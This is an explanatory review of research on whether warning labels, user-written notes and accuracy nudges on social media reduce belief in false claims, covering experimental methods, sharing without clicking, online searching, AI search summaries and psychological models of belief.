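# Do warning labels and nudges on social media reduce belief in false claims?

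## What is being measured, and what labels and nudges are

Social media companies can delete a false post or show it to fewer people, or they can leave it up and change what readers see around it. Warning labels, corrections written by other users and reminders to think about accuracy all do the latter. Deleting posts raises objections about free expression, whereas a notice leaves the post there for people to read, believe or share. Researchers have mostly used experiments to study how much such notices change what readers believe.

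The research is young. Murphy, de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *What do we study when we study misinformation?*, collected 759 studies that showed people false claims about the real world and measured their responses, including three from 2016 and 312 from 2021. Of these, 78% measured belief, meaning how accurate a person rates a claim to be, and about 18% measured sharing intention, meaning how likely a person says they are to share a post. Researchers observed people's actual sharing in only five studies.

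### The devices

A warning label marks a particular post as false, disputed or misleading. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's online toolbox of measures against misinformation (2024) gives the example of a false headline with a "Rated False" tag. Somebody has to check a post before a platform can attach the tag. A source credibility label rates the publisher rather than the post, for example with one to five stars beside the headline. It covers stories that nobody has checked, but a false story from a reputable outlet will still appear with the outlet's good rating.

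User-written notes are corrections that ordinary users draft and other users rate. The platform shows a note under the post if its ratings are good enough. Community Notes, on X and on Meta's platforms, works this way.

An accuracy prompt is a message or question that draws a user's attention to accuracy without identifying any post as false. In the most common version, the user reads one headline and says whether it is accurate to the best of their knowledge. Friction puts a small obstacle between reading and sharing. A platform might ask the user to open an article before sharing it, and in one experiment participants had to explain how they knew that a headline was true or false. Experimenters sometimes combine these devices. According to *Assessing the role of conspiracy beliefs in oncological treatment decisions*, many so-called accuracy prompts also contain a general warning that false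 content may be coming, which could make people doubt everything that follows.

A nudge is a change in how a platform presents a choice that alters behaviour while leaving every option open. Accuracy prompts and friction are the clearest cases. A user who has just answered a question about accuracy, for example, can still share anything. According to The Communication Initiative's *Toolbox of Individual-level Interventions against Online Misinformation*, a summary of the Max Planck project, nudges target behaviour, "boosts" such as media literacy lessons target skills, and refutations target beliefs. Warning labels fit this scheme awkwardly because they leave every option open, as nudges do, but also give the reader information. *Countering Misinformation*, a review of the same field, puts them in a separate category.

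### The headline experiment

Most of the evidence on labels and nudges comes from one kind of experiment. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues, 2020) reports a typical one. In March 2020, the researchers recruited 853 American adults who used Facebook or Twitter. They showed them 15 false headlines about COVID-19, which fact-checkers or medical authorities had rejected, and 15 true ones from mainstream news outlets. The headlines appeared in random order, each formatted as a Facebook post with a picture and an opening sentence. Participants were randomly split into two groups. One group answered yes or no to the question "To the best of your knowledge, is the claim in the above headline accurate?", and the other answered whether they would consider sharing the story online.

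To test a label or nudge, researchers also randomly assign participants to two groups. One group sees the headlines with a label or answers a prompt first, and the other sees only the headlines. Because assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference between their answers larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the label or prompt.

The studies test headlines rather than full stories because people on social media mostly read headlines without clicking through, which is the reason *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* gives for the same choice. Judging headlines alone is harder. In the experiments in *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news*, people judged news better when they saw the full article than when they saw only the headline and opening sentence.

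Pennycook and colleagues found that whether a headline was true made much more difference to whether people called it accurate (about two-thirds of a standard deviation) than to whether they would share it (about an eighth of a standard deviation). About the false headlines, 32.4% more people were willing to share them than thought them accurate.

A treatment may change what people share without changing what they believe, or the reverse. People share things because they are funny, alarming or flattering to their side, and may not consider whether they are accurate. An accuracy prompt could therefore reduce sharing without changing any beliefs, by reminding users of doubts they already had when they decide whether to share a headline. Pennycook and Rand, in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, report that prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by 10%.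 A warning label can affect belief more directly because it tells readers something they may not have known. Yet a reader who accepts the label may still share the post to mock it.

Asking people whether a headline is accurate is, in effect, an accuracy prompt. This is a good reason to put the two questions to separate groups. It also makes surveys poorly suited to detecting any effect of accuracy prompts on belief, because the comparison group gets the prompt as well.

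### Discernment, and two ways to report a fall

A label or nudge that makes people doubt false headlines may also make them doubt true ones. Researchers therefore compute discernment, the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. Someone who would share 9 of 15 true headlines and 3 of 15 false ones has a sharing discernment of 0.6 − 0.2, or 0.4. If the same person would instead share 12 of the false ones, the score is −0.2.

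Some invented numbers show what measuring discernment adds. Suppose that without any treatment people rate 60% of true headlines and 30% of false ones as accurate, so discernment is 30 percentage points. A platform then puts a warning label on the false headlines, and belief in them falls by 27.6%, which is the average fall in actual experiments on fact-checkers' labels. This is a relative reduction, meaning a share of the starting level, so belief in the false headlines drops by 8.3 percentage points (27.6% of 30) to 21.7%, and discernment rises to 38.3 points. Now suppose that another treatment, perhaps a stern message about fake news, lowers belief in both kinds of headline by 8 points, which leaves discernment at 30 points.

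| Invented case | Belief in true headlines | Belief in false headlines | Discernment | Relative fall in false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 60% | 30% | 30 points | – |
| Label on false headlines | 60% | 21.7% | 38.3 points | 27.6% |
| Message that breeds general doubt | 52% | 22% | 30 points | 26.7% |

The message has not helped anyone tell true from false, but a researcher who showed people only false headlines would miss this. They would record relative falls in belief of 27.6% and 26.7% and conclude that the treatments were about equally good. The message may well have done harm, because true posts far outnumber false ones. In a feed of 95 true posts and 5 false ones (also invented numbers), if belief in every post fell by 8 points, the average reader would believe 0.4 fewer false posts and 7.6 fewer true ones.

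In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should use discernment as the main outcome but also report the true and false ratings separately, because discernment can rise in several ways. A treatment that raised belief in false headlines by 5 points and in true ones by 10 would count as a success. Subtracting belief in false headlines from belief in true ones also treats one false belief avoided as worth one true belief gained, and Guay and colleagues want anyone who weighs the two differently to say so before running the experiment. The practice they recommend was uncommon in the studies Murphy and colleagues counted, of which 45% showed people both true and false items and under 7% reported discernment.

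Altay and Pfänder also object that discernment, as a simple difference, mixes up the ability to tell true from false with a general readiness to say "accurate". Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates the two. In this theory, each headline seems more or less plausible to a reader, who calls it accurate if its plausibility passes some threshold. If readers who accept 80% of true headlines and 50% of false ones raise their threshold and change nothing else, their acceptance rates can fall to about 66% and 34% under the standard version of the model. Discernment then rises from 30 points to nearly 33, although the readers are no better at telling true from false. This distortion is modest, but so are several of the effects in this field.

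### Three kinds of evidence

The headline experiment is a survey experiment, in which people are randomly assigned to different versions of a questionnaire. The researcher controls every detail, down to the wording of a label, and can ask about belief directly. But the experiment cannot show how people behave under ordinary conditions, with friends watching and a feed to scroll. Pennycook and colleagues cite evidence that the headlines people say they would share do get more shares on Twitter. This supports comparisons between headlines, but it does not establish that a label or nudge that lowers stated sharing by a tenth will lower real sharing by as much.

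A randomised trial on a live platform comes closer to answering that. The platform, or a researcher who buys advertising on it, shows the label or nudge to a random group of users and compares their later behaviour with that of the rest. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024) reports two such trials, which covered 33 million people on Facebook and about 76,000 on Twitter. Users often do not know that they are in a trial, so they behave as they normally would, but they also have not consented. Logs of clicks and shares do not record beliefs, so researchers must also survey users to measure those. If a treated user decides against sharing a false post, untreated friends never see it and so cannot share it either, which means the measured gap between the groups understates the effect.

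The main obstacle is that independent researchers can seldom change what a platform shows. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, use warning labels as their running example and describe workarounds. Researchers can build a mock feed and record what people do, but participants know it is a study. They can also ask volunteers to install a browser plugin that adds labels to their real feed, but this tests only the sort of people who will install it. Condom-Tibau and colleagues see more promise in open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can run their own feeds and labelling services.

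Observational data are records of what happened on a platform without random assignment. They are the best source on coverage and timing, such as how many false posts get a label and how many hours that takes. They are much weaker on effects. If moderators label the posts that are spreading fastest, labelled posts will have more shares than unlabelled ones, even if every label reduced sharing. If labels arrive when a post has nearly stopped spreading, sharing will drop afterwards, but it would have dropped anyway. Analysts can try to match labelled posts with similar unlabelled ones, but the quality of the comparison depends on how close the match is.

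### The limits of survey ratings

Survey ratings are the only direct measure of belief that most of these studies have, and three weaknesses affect how far to trust them.

Pennycook, Binnendyk and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Practical Guide to Doing Behavioral Research on Fake News and Misinformation* that the choice of headlines can decide a study's result, and that a researcher's own biases easily influence that choice. They recommend testing headlines on a separate sample beforehand, as they did with 224. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, show that the choice may matter a lot. They pooled accuracy ratings from 194,438 people in 40 countries and found that people distinguished true from false news well, and that their errors leaned towards doubting true stories. Nearly all the false items came from fact-checking sites. In the three papers that instead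 took fresh headlines automatically from news outlets, people were worse at telling true from false and leaned towards believing too much.

Belief in the false headlines also starts low. Pfänder and Altay converted every rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and found an average of 0.60 for true news and 0.36 for false, close to the invented figures above. When belief starts low, a large relative reduction can be a small absolute one. A 27.6% reduction is 8.3 percentage points if 30% of people believed the headline to begin with, and under 3 points if 10% did. Pfänder and Altay suggest that asking people to judge accuracy may itself have sharpened their judgement, so the same people could be less discerning when scrolling at home than their ratings imply.

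The third weakness is that participants know they are in a study and may give the answer they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. Warning labels seem especially prone to it, because a participant who sees "Rated False" under a headline and is then asked whether the headline is accurate can easily tell which answer is expected. Some of the measured fall in belief may therefore be politeness. Asking the same people again some weeks later, without the label, would help to separate real changes in belief from polite answers, but few researchers have waited. Murphy and colleagues found that fewer than 7% of 759 studies had any delay between the false claim and the question about it, and two had a delay of a month or more.

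## How often people check a source before they believe or share

Survey researchers ask people to judge each headline, but people on a real feed have to decide for themselves to check a story, by opening the link, looking at who published it or searching for other coverage. Warning labels and accuracy prompts partly substitute for this checking. How much they can add depends on how often people already check and whether checking helps.

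### Sharing without clicking

The largest body of evidence comes from Facebook. Sundar, Snyder and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, analysed over 35 million public posts with links from 2017 to 2020 and found that about 75% of the shares came from people who had not clicked on the link. *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles*, from NJIT, the New Jersey university where Snyder teaches, puts the number of these shares at about 80 billion over the four years.

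The researchers calculated this figure from a dataset that Meta released through Social Science One, a research consortium at Harvard. Meta's *Private environment data tables* lists its contents. For each link, the dataset has counts of the users who viewed, clicked and shared it, split by month, country, age, gender and political leaning. Another column counts the users who shared a post containing the link but "did not actually click on the link themselves". The figure could not have been calculated without this column, because if a link has 1,000 clicks and 400 shares, the 400 sharers may all have clicked, or none of them. Facebook had therefore matched clicks to shares user by user, and the researchers received only the totals.

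Meta also added random noise to the counts to protect privacy. Snyder told NJIT that the noise matters less for links with more than 2,395 shares, which are the ones the team analysed. The 75% figure therefore applies to widely shared links, and people may behave differently with links that only a few friends have posted.

Partisans shared links without clicking more than politically neutral users did, most of all when the content matched their own politics. Meta's outside fact-checkers had rated 2,969 of the links false. According to Penn State, where Sundar works, users shared these over 41 million times without clicking, about 14,000 times per link. Conservative users accounted for 77% of those shares and liberal users for 14%, probably because 76–82% of the false links came from conservative news sites. Snyder urges caution about this split because fact-checkers had rated only a small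 portion of the posts. The 41 million shares were about one in 2,000 of all shares without clicking. The real proportion of falsehoods must be higher, because most false stories never reach a fact-checker, but sharing without clicking is far more widespread than false news.

Sharing a link without clicking it is weak evidence that the sharer believed the story. The log covers one link on one platform, so a person who read the article on the newspaper's own site, or saw the same news on television, still counts as not having clicked. Dolan (2024), in *Study finds 75% of Facebook shares are made without reading the content*, points out that some people may be resharing something familiar. Meta's description of the column mentions organised campaigns, whose members post links to spread them. Other people share a story to mock it. The researchers had only totals, so they could not tell which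 of these reasons applied to any individual.

The figures from Facebook are good evidence that most people decide to share based on a headline, a picture and a short summary, which is also what participants see in the headline experiments. Opening a false article can help, because an absurd story often looks worse at full length, but it does not show whether anyone else confirms the story.

### What the publisher's name adds

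Readers can see which site a link leads to without opening it. Facebook and YouTube have added information about publishers, expecting readers to use it. Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020) tested this idea in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, using 12 true and 12 false headlines in Facebook's format. They randomly assigned 562 Americans to see the headlines with no publisher, with the web address in small grey type as on Facebook, or with a large banner showing the publisher's logo. The gap between true and false headlines was about the same in all three groups, for accuracy ratings and for sharing intentions. In a second experiment with 1,845 people, they compared the grey type with the banner and again found no difference.

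Dias and colleagues propose that naming the publisher had no effect because it usually adds nothing to what readers can learn from the headline. They asked 250 other people how much they trusted the publishers of the 24 headlines. Trust in a publisher correlated at 0.73 with how accurate its headline had seemed to people who weren't shown the publisher. With 600 headlines from 60 mainstream, hyperpartisan and fake-news sites, the correlation was lower, at 0.53 in one sample and 0.43 in another.

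On this account, naming the publisher should matter only when people's trust in it doesn't match how plausible the headline is. The results of a final experiment with 2,007 people fit this prediction. Naming a distrusted publisher lowered ratings of its plausible headlines but had little effect on ratings of its implausible ones, while naming a mainstream publisher raised ratings of its implausible headlines.

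The researchers then checked the 120 headlines from distrusted sites that readers had found plausible. They found that 65 were entirely true and 34 were at least partly false, but could not determine whether the other 21 were true. Reminding readers of the publisher would therefore have lowered belief in about two true headlines for every false one.

Pfänder and Altay also found no significant difference in discernment between experiments that displayed a source and experiments that did not. But correlations of 0.43 and 0.53 are far from perfect, and a source's name doesn't help a reader who has never heard of the site. A source credibility label includes a judgement of the source as well as its name, so these results don't establish what effect such labels have. Researchers have since tested these labels in a field trial with real news readers.

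### Leaving the page to check it

Professional fact-checkers evaluate a website by leaving it almost at once and opening new browser tabs to see what others say about it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford named this lateral reading. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), they watched 45 people evaluate live websites: 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates. One task compared the sites of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from it. Every fact-checker judged the Academy's site more reliable, while most of the students preferred the College's. The historians and students tended to stay on the page and judge it by its official-looking logo, its web address and what it said about itself.

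A sample of 45 people, most of them from one elite university, cannot show how common the skill is. For *Students' Civic Online Reasoning* (2021), Joel Breakstone, Mark Smith and colleagues, also at Stanford, gave six tasks to 3,446 American high school students, who could use the internet freely. On four of the tasks, over 90% of students earned no credit. About half accepted an anonymous video as strong evidence of voter fraud in the United States. The video was filmed in Russia, and only three students traced it to its source. Because this was a test and the question invited suspicion, the students were presumably checking more than they would at home.

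### When searching raises belief

Social media companies, charities and government agencies have all advised people to search online for stories they doubt. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested that advice in five experiments. In the first, they sent popular new articles to 3,006 Americans within 48 hours of publication and encouraged a random half to search online before judging them. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common verdict determined which counted as false or misleading. The encouragement made participants 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, from a base of about 30%.

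In the next three experiments, people rated an article, searched, and then rated it again. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had called a false article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had called it true changed to false. The result was similar when new participants judged the same articles at least three months after publication, by which time fact-checks might have appeared, and when the articles were about COVID-19.

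Aslett and colleagues measured belief in true articles too, so the change in discernment follows by subtraction.

| Experiment (changes in percentage points) | False articles rated true | True articles rated true | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3. As 2, months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
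| 4. As 2, new COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5. Separate groups, search required | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

Searching made people more likely to believe the stories they looked up, whether true or false. Its effect on their ability to tell true from false depended on the design of the experiment. This ability improved slightly in experiments that compared people who searched with people who did not, but worsened in those where people revised an earlier answer after searching. Most people already believed the true stories from mainstream outlets, so there was little room for that belief to rise. The gains on true news came largely from low-quality outlets, whose true stories readers could find reported elsewhere. "Searching backfires" is therefore too simple a summary, but none of the five experiments found that searching reduced belief in false stories.

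The fifth experiment, in which participants installed a browser plugin that recorded their Google results, suggests why. Of those searching about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site in their results, compared with 15% of those searching about a true one. Belief in false articles rose among people who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable sites.

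A data void is a topic or phrase on which a search engine has little credible material to return. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included "engineered", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did. People who pasted in a false article's headline or web address saw at least one unreliable site 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searchers. About 9% of searches used a pasted headline or address, and people with weaker digital skills were more likely to search this way. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) summarises later work that has also linked searches reusing an article's vocabulary to poorer results and more trust in false news.

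Google's results were not randomly assigned, so people who got poor ones may have differed in other ways. The fact-checkers agreed only moderately on which articles were false. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles whose verdict did not depend on one fact-checker, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments. Participants also searched because a researcher told them to. Among people in the comparison groups who searched on their own, belief in false articles was again higher, though they may differ from people who do not search.

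*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports the opposite result. After 104 participants had watched videos containing false claims about the pandemic and then searched online, their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Perhaps the claims in the videos were already well known enough for a search to turn up rebuttals, whereas Aslett and colleagues mostly chose articles that were a day or two old. If so, the advice to search is worst when a false story is spreading fastest. Neither result counts against lateral reading as fact-checkers practise it, because typing a headline into Google looks for more of the same story, while a lateral reader checks who is behind the site.

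### The sources behind AI answers

Aslett and colleagues ran their experiments between late 2019 and late 2021, before Google began placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many search results in 2024. Each Overview links to the pages it draws on. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults throughout March 2025, including 91,121 visits to Google search pages. About 18% of searches produced an Overview, and people clicked on a source it cited in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when there was an Overview and in 15% when there was not.

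The 1% figure covers only the first three links in each Overview. The researchers collected the pages in April, so a few Overviews may have differed from those that people saw. Questions that produce an Overview may also need no further reading, but the gap in ordinary clicks remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of the query.

An experiment gives firmer evidence that the summaries themselves discourage clicking. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 to install a browser extension. The extension removed Overviews for a randomly chosen group, leaving no gap on the page. On searches that would have produced an Overview, people without one clicked on 0.61 ordinary results per search, and people with one clicked on 0.38, a relative reduction of 38%. In a summary from July, Agarwal (2026)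 gives the reduction as 39.8%. The experiment did not measure clicks on the cited sources separately, but it rules out the explanation that people who see Overviews had less need to click in the first place. Overviews were also more common by then, appearing on about 42% of the searches, though this was a different sample.

Readers miss a moderate amount by not opening the sources. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of them, usually because the page did not mention the point. Unsupported claims may still be true. The cited sites were on the whole more credible than the other results on the first page, so an Overview could conceivably help some people avoid a data void. But whether a page supported a claim was largely independent of the site's quality, so readers learn little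 from a reputable name about whether the source supports the sentence beside it.

Figures on how often chatbot users check sources are self-reported. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), weekly use of generative AI tools in six countries rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025, though only a small share of the public uses chatbots for news. The Decoder reports that 4% of all respondents in 27 markets say they always or often click from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. Press Gazette gives a figure of 42%, but among people who use chatbots for news. The 4% and 42% figures are compatible if about a tenth of people use chatbots for news. People who click through from chatbots are more likely than search users to say they want to verify a fact or check the source. The 42% is probably too high, since Pew's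 browsing records show that almost nobody opens the sources in an AI Overview, although chatbot users may behave differently from search users.

Format may affect belief as well. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero gave 405 people in Poland, mostly students, the same four health texts laid out as a news article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a forum post. The two false texts, one of which promoted urine therapy, seemed more credible as a chatbot's answer or a forum post than as an article, so the effect is not specific to AI.

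### Whether people are too sceptical already

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are more stubborn than gullible. He says they reject a new claim if it doesn't fit what they already believe, or if its source hasn't been reliable or doesn't seem to mean them well. Mercier points out that propaganda, political campaigns and advertising change few minds, and work best on people who already half agreed. His view conflicts with the theory that people automatically believe a claim as they understand it. It also makes sharing articles without reading them look less alarming, since someone who discounts implausible headlines and distrusted sites does not need to investigate each post.

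The findings of Dias and colleagues fit this account well, because readers who saw no publisher's name rated headlines much as they would have if they had known the source. Pfänder and Altay provide the broadest support. Across the 303 results they pooled, ratings leaned towards doubting true news by about a third of a standard deviation. In the studies with data on individuals, 59% of people leaned towards doubt and 35% towards belief.

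People doubted stories that went against their politics much more than stories that suited them, for which they showed no significant lean toward belief or doubt. They were about equally good at telling true from false in both cases. Partisans in these experiments therefore rejected too much news from the other side. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more to gain from getting people to accept true news than from getting them to reject false news.

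It is unclear how much weight this finding deserves. The lean towards doubt was about half a standard deviation in studies that used a four-point scale and close to zero in those that used a seven-point scale, a difference that Pfänder and Altay find hard to interpret. It was also stronger when headlines came with a picture and opening sentence, as on Facebook, than when people read only the text of the headline. It reversed in the three papers that used fresh headlines, perhaps because falsehoods that fact-checkers have already exposed are unusually easy to spot. On a real feed, people most need their own judgement for stories that nobody has checked yet.

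## Whether reading a claim is enough to start believing it

Mercier's view that people compare a new claim with what they already know before accepting it conflicts with the older view that people accept a sentence as soon as they understand it and have to make an effort to reject it. If readers believe first, a warning label has to undo a belief, and people scrolling in a hurry will keep many false ones. If readers can leave a claim undecided, the label only has to give them a reason to reject it.

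### Two models of belief

Both views come from seventeenth-century philosophy. René Descartes held that the mind first takes in an idea without judging it, and then accepts or rejects it. Baruch Spinoza held that taking in an idea already means accepting it, and that rejecting it is a further step. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) turned these positions into two models that researchers could test against each other. Psychologists call them the Cartesian and Spinozan models.

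Gilbert and colleagues compare the mind to a library. A Cartesian librarian reads each new book and tags it as fiction or non-fiction. A Spinozan librarian tags only the fiction, which saves a great deal of work because most of the books are non-fiction. If both librarians have time to finish, they classify every book the same way. But if someone asks about a new novel before it has been read, the Cartesian librarian does not know what it is, while the Spinozan librarian takes it for non-fiction because it has no tag.

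The Spinozan model therefore predicts that people interrupted just as they learn whether a claim is true will mistake false claims for true ones, but not true claims for false ones. The Cartesian model predicts that an interruption will affect both kinds of claim alike.

### Interrupted readers

In the first experiment, 35 women at the University of Texas read 28 statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", which supposedly defined Hopi words. The words were nonsense, so nobody could judge the statements from knowledge. Each statement stayed on the screen for eight seconds, and after most of them the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the participant had to press a button as fast as possible. At the end, the researchers asked which statements had been true.

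The interruption did not reduce participants' accuracy on true statements, which was 55% without it and 58% with it. On false statements, accuracy fell from 55% to 35%. Participants mistook 33% of the interrupted false statements for true ones, but only 17% of the interrupted true statements for false ones. The Spinozan model predicts this pattern, but the evidence was thin. Each woman saw only two interrupted false statements, and the rise in false statements taken for true narrowly missed statistical significance.

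A second experiment used faces instead of sentences. Twenty women watched videos of 16 smiling men, and a caption told them whether each man's happiness was real or faked. When a tone task interrupted them, their accuracy on real smiles hardly changed (60% without it, 65% with it), but on faked smiles it fell from 65% to 35%. For half of the faces the caption came first, but knowing in advance that a smile was faked did not help the women. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people may be unable to adopt a sceptical attitude in advance. If that were right, a general warning that some posts are false would do little for a distracted reader.

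In a third experiment, 30 students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark. Students who had quickly read a false statement about glarks, without having to judge it, were more likely to call it true when asked about it a few seconds later.

In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone then looked at what people did with false information. As Marsh and Yang (2017) describe the procedure, participants played a judge and read reports of two robberies, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime seem worse, for instance by giving the robber a gun, and the other less serious. Half of the participants did a second task while reading. These distracted readers acted as though they believed the red statements, including when they recommended prison sentences, even though they had known throughout that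 red meant false. In another experiment, time pressure had a similar effect on how much people liked a student they had read about.

### When it helps to know that a claim is false

In *Believe It or Not*, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) suspected that the nonsense words had produced the result. If a twyrin is not a doctor, it could be anything else, so the reader has nothing to remember except the original sentence with a "false" mark attached. Other statements are informative when false. Someone who learns that George does not own a television, for example, has learned something unusual about him and can remember that instead.

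Hasson and colleagues showed 20 Princeton students photographs of people, each with a statement that was true or false of that person, and interrupted some trials with a tone. When learning that a statement was false revealed little about the person, as with "this person drinks tea for breakfast", the interruption harmed memory only for false statements, as Gilbert had found. When learning that it was false was informative, the interruption did not affect memory for either kind, and participants remembered which statements were false as well as they remembered which were true.

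The second experiment tested whether people treat an unmarked claim as true. Sixteen students read statements such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best", then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was a word. People recognise a word faster when something has just brought it to mind. The students recognised "optimist" in 626 milliseconds on average after a statement marked true, 721 after one marked false and 698 after one not yet marked. If readers accepted unmarked statements automatically, the unmarked time should have matched the "true" time, but it was much closer to the "false" one.

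This evidence is also limited, because both samples were small and the statements stayed on the screen for four seconds, long enough for a reader to accept a claim and then reject it. The finding about informative falsehoods also may not apply to typical false headlines, which report something startling, such as a politician's arrest. Learning that the politician was not arrested tells the reader almost nothing, because most politicians are never arrested. Such headlines resemble the uninformative statements, which the interruption did make people misremember.

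Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann point out that most of the support for the Spinozan model comes from invented facts, like those about the glark, which readers cannot check against anything. Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025) recount in *Processing of veracity cues* that in Richter and colleagues' own experiments, people seemed to check familiar kinds of information quickly while reading. *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way in the Battle*, a review of similar findings, presents evidence that people also reject claims spontaneously, without separate effort. However, Antes and colleagues also cite work by Pantazi and colleagues in which people believed false information by default even though nothing distracted them.

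### Separating memory from guessing

A more basic problem with Gilbert's experiments is that people who forget whether a statement was true will guess. Raw error rates don't separate guesses from memories, so people who guess "true" more often than "false" will seem to remember true statements better than false ones.

In the smiling-faces results, for example, interrupted viewers were right about 65% of the real smiles and 35% of the faked ones. People who remembered nothing and answered "real" 65% of the time would have produced the same figures. A defender of Spinoza can reply that interrupted viewers favored "real" because they initially believed the smiles were real, since uninterrupted viewers showed no such preference (by the same arithmetic, they answered "real" about 47% of the time). The percentages are compatible with both explanations.

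Gilbert and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They included definitions that participants had never seen, and participants who mistook these for old ones called them false more often than true. Participants also did not hesitate longer over interrupted statements, whereas people who were guessing might have. But a person can recognise a statement and still have forgotten whether it was marked true or false, and their guess may then differ from a guess about an unfamiliar statement.

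Later researchers tried to account for guessing. Street and Richardson reported in 2015 that, when they did so, their results favoured the Cartesian model. According to Antes and colleagues, participants in a related study by Street and Kingstone showed a bias towards "true" only when they could not answer "unsure". Gilbert's first experiment had no "unsure" button, and its "no information" button meant that no mark had followed the statement.

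In papers from 2013 and 2019, Nadarevic and Erdfelder used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. In most of their experiments, people remembered equally well whether a statement had been marked true or false. Distracting people with a second task harmed their memory for both kinds of mark on trivia statements. On nonsense statements like Gilbert's, it harmed memory only for "true" marks, the reverse of the Spinozan prediction.

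Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, used the same method to test whether the answer depends on how many false claims people expect. They showed 208 German speakers, recruited online, 60 claims about fictitious brands, such as "Gaton jam consists of fruits cooked directly without additives." They asked participants to imagine that a consumer institute had tested the claims. A green badge with a thumb up marked a claim as true, a red badge with a thumb down marked it as false, and 12 claims had no badge. One group saw 36 claims marked true and 12 marked false, and the other group saw the reverse. Participants then saw the 60 claims mixed with 30 new ones and had to say whether they had seen each one before and, if so, which badge it had carried.

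In the statistical model behind the analysis, a participant can arrive at the answer "true" for a claim marked true in three ways.

1. The participant recognises the claim, with probability D, and remembers the badge, with probability d.
2. The participant recognises the claim but has forgotten the badge. They guess that there was one, with probability a_fb, and that it was "true", with probability a_true.
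3. The participant does not recognise the claim. They guess that it is old, with probability b, that it had a badge, with probability g_fb, and that the badge was "true", with probability g_true.

Adding the three routes together gives

P("true" | marked true) = D·d + D(1 − d)·a_fb·a_true + (1 − D)·b·g_fb·g_true

In the group that saw mostly true claims, Nadarevic and Bell estimated D at 0.53 and d at 0.62 for claims marked true. If we assume, for illustration, that every guess has a probability of 0.5, the first route contributes 0.53 × 0.62 = 0.33, the second 0.53 × 0.38 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the third 0.47 × 0.125 = 0.06. The participant answers "true" 44% of the time, and a quarter of those correct answers come from lucky guesses rather than memory.

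The researchers estimated how people guessed from the pattern of answers to all four kinds of claim (true, false, unmarked and new), rather than assuming that "true" and "false" were equally likely guesses. People who had recognised a claim and thought it had carried a badge guessed "true" 66% of the time in the mostly true group and 26% of the time in the mostly false group. Putting all the estimates into the formula, and into its counterpart for wrong answers, shows how such guessing affects the raw errors.

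| Group | "True" badge remembered (d) | "False" badge remembered (d) | False claims called true | True claims called false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly true claims | 0.62 | 0.66 | 13% | 6% |
| Mostly false claims | 0.61 | 0.57 | 7% | 19% |

The first row shows the same imbalance in errors that Gilbert found, with people mistaking false claims for true ones about twice as often as the reverse. In the second row the imbalance is reversed. But both groups remembered the two badges about equally well, and the small differences were not statistically significant. The errors alone would wrongly suggest that the first group was Spinozan and the second the opposite.

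The Spinozan model predicts worse memory for "true" badges, because a claim tagged as true should look the same in memory as a claim with no tag. Nadarevic and Bell chose a sample large enough to give them a 95% chance of detecting a gap of 0.15, so they could have missed a smaller one. They also ruled out a third possibility, that people tag whatever surprises them. Surprise helped people recognise the claims (D was 0.64 for false claims among mostly true ones), but it didn't help them remember the badges.

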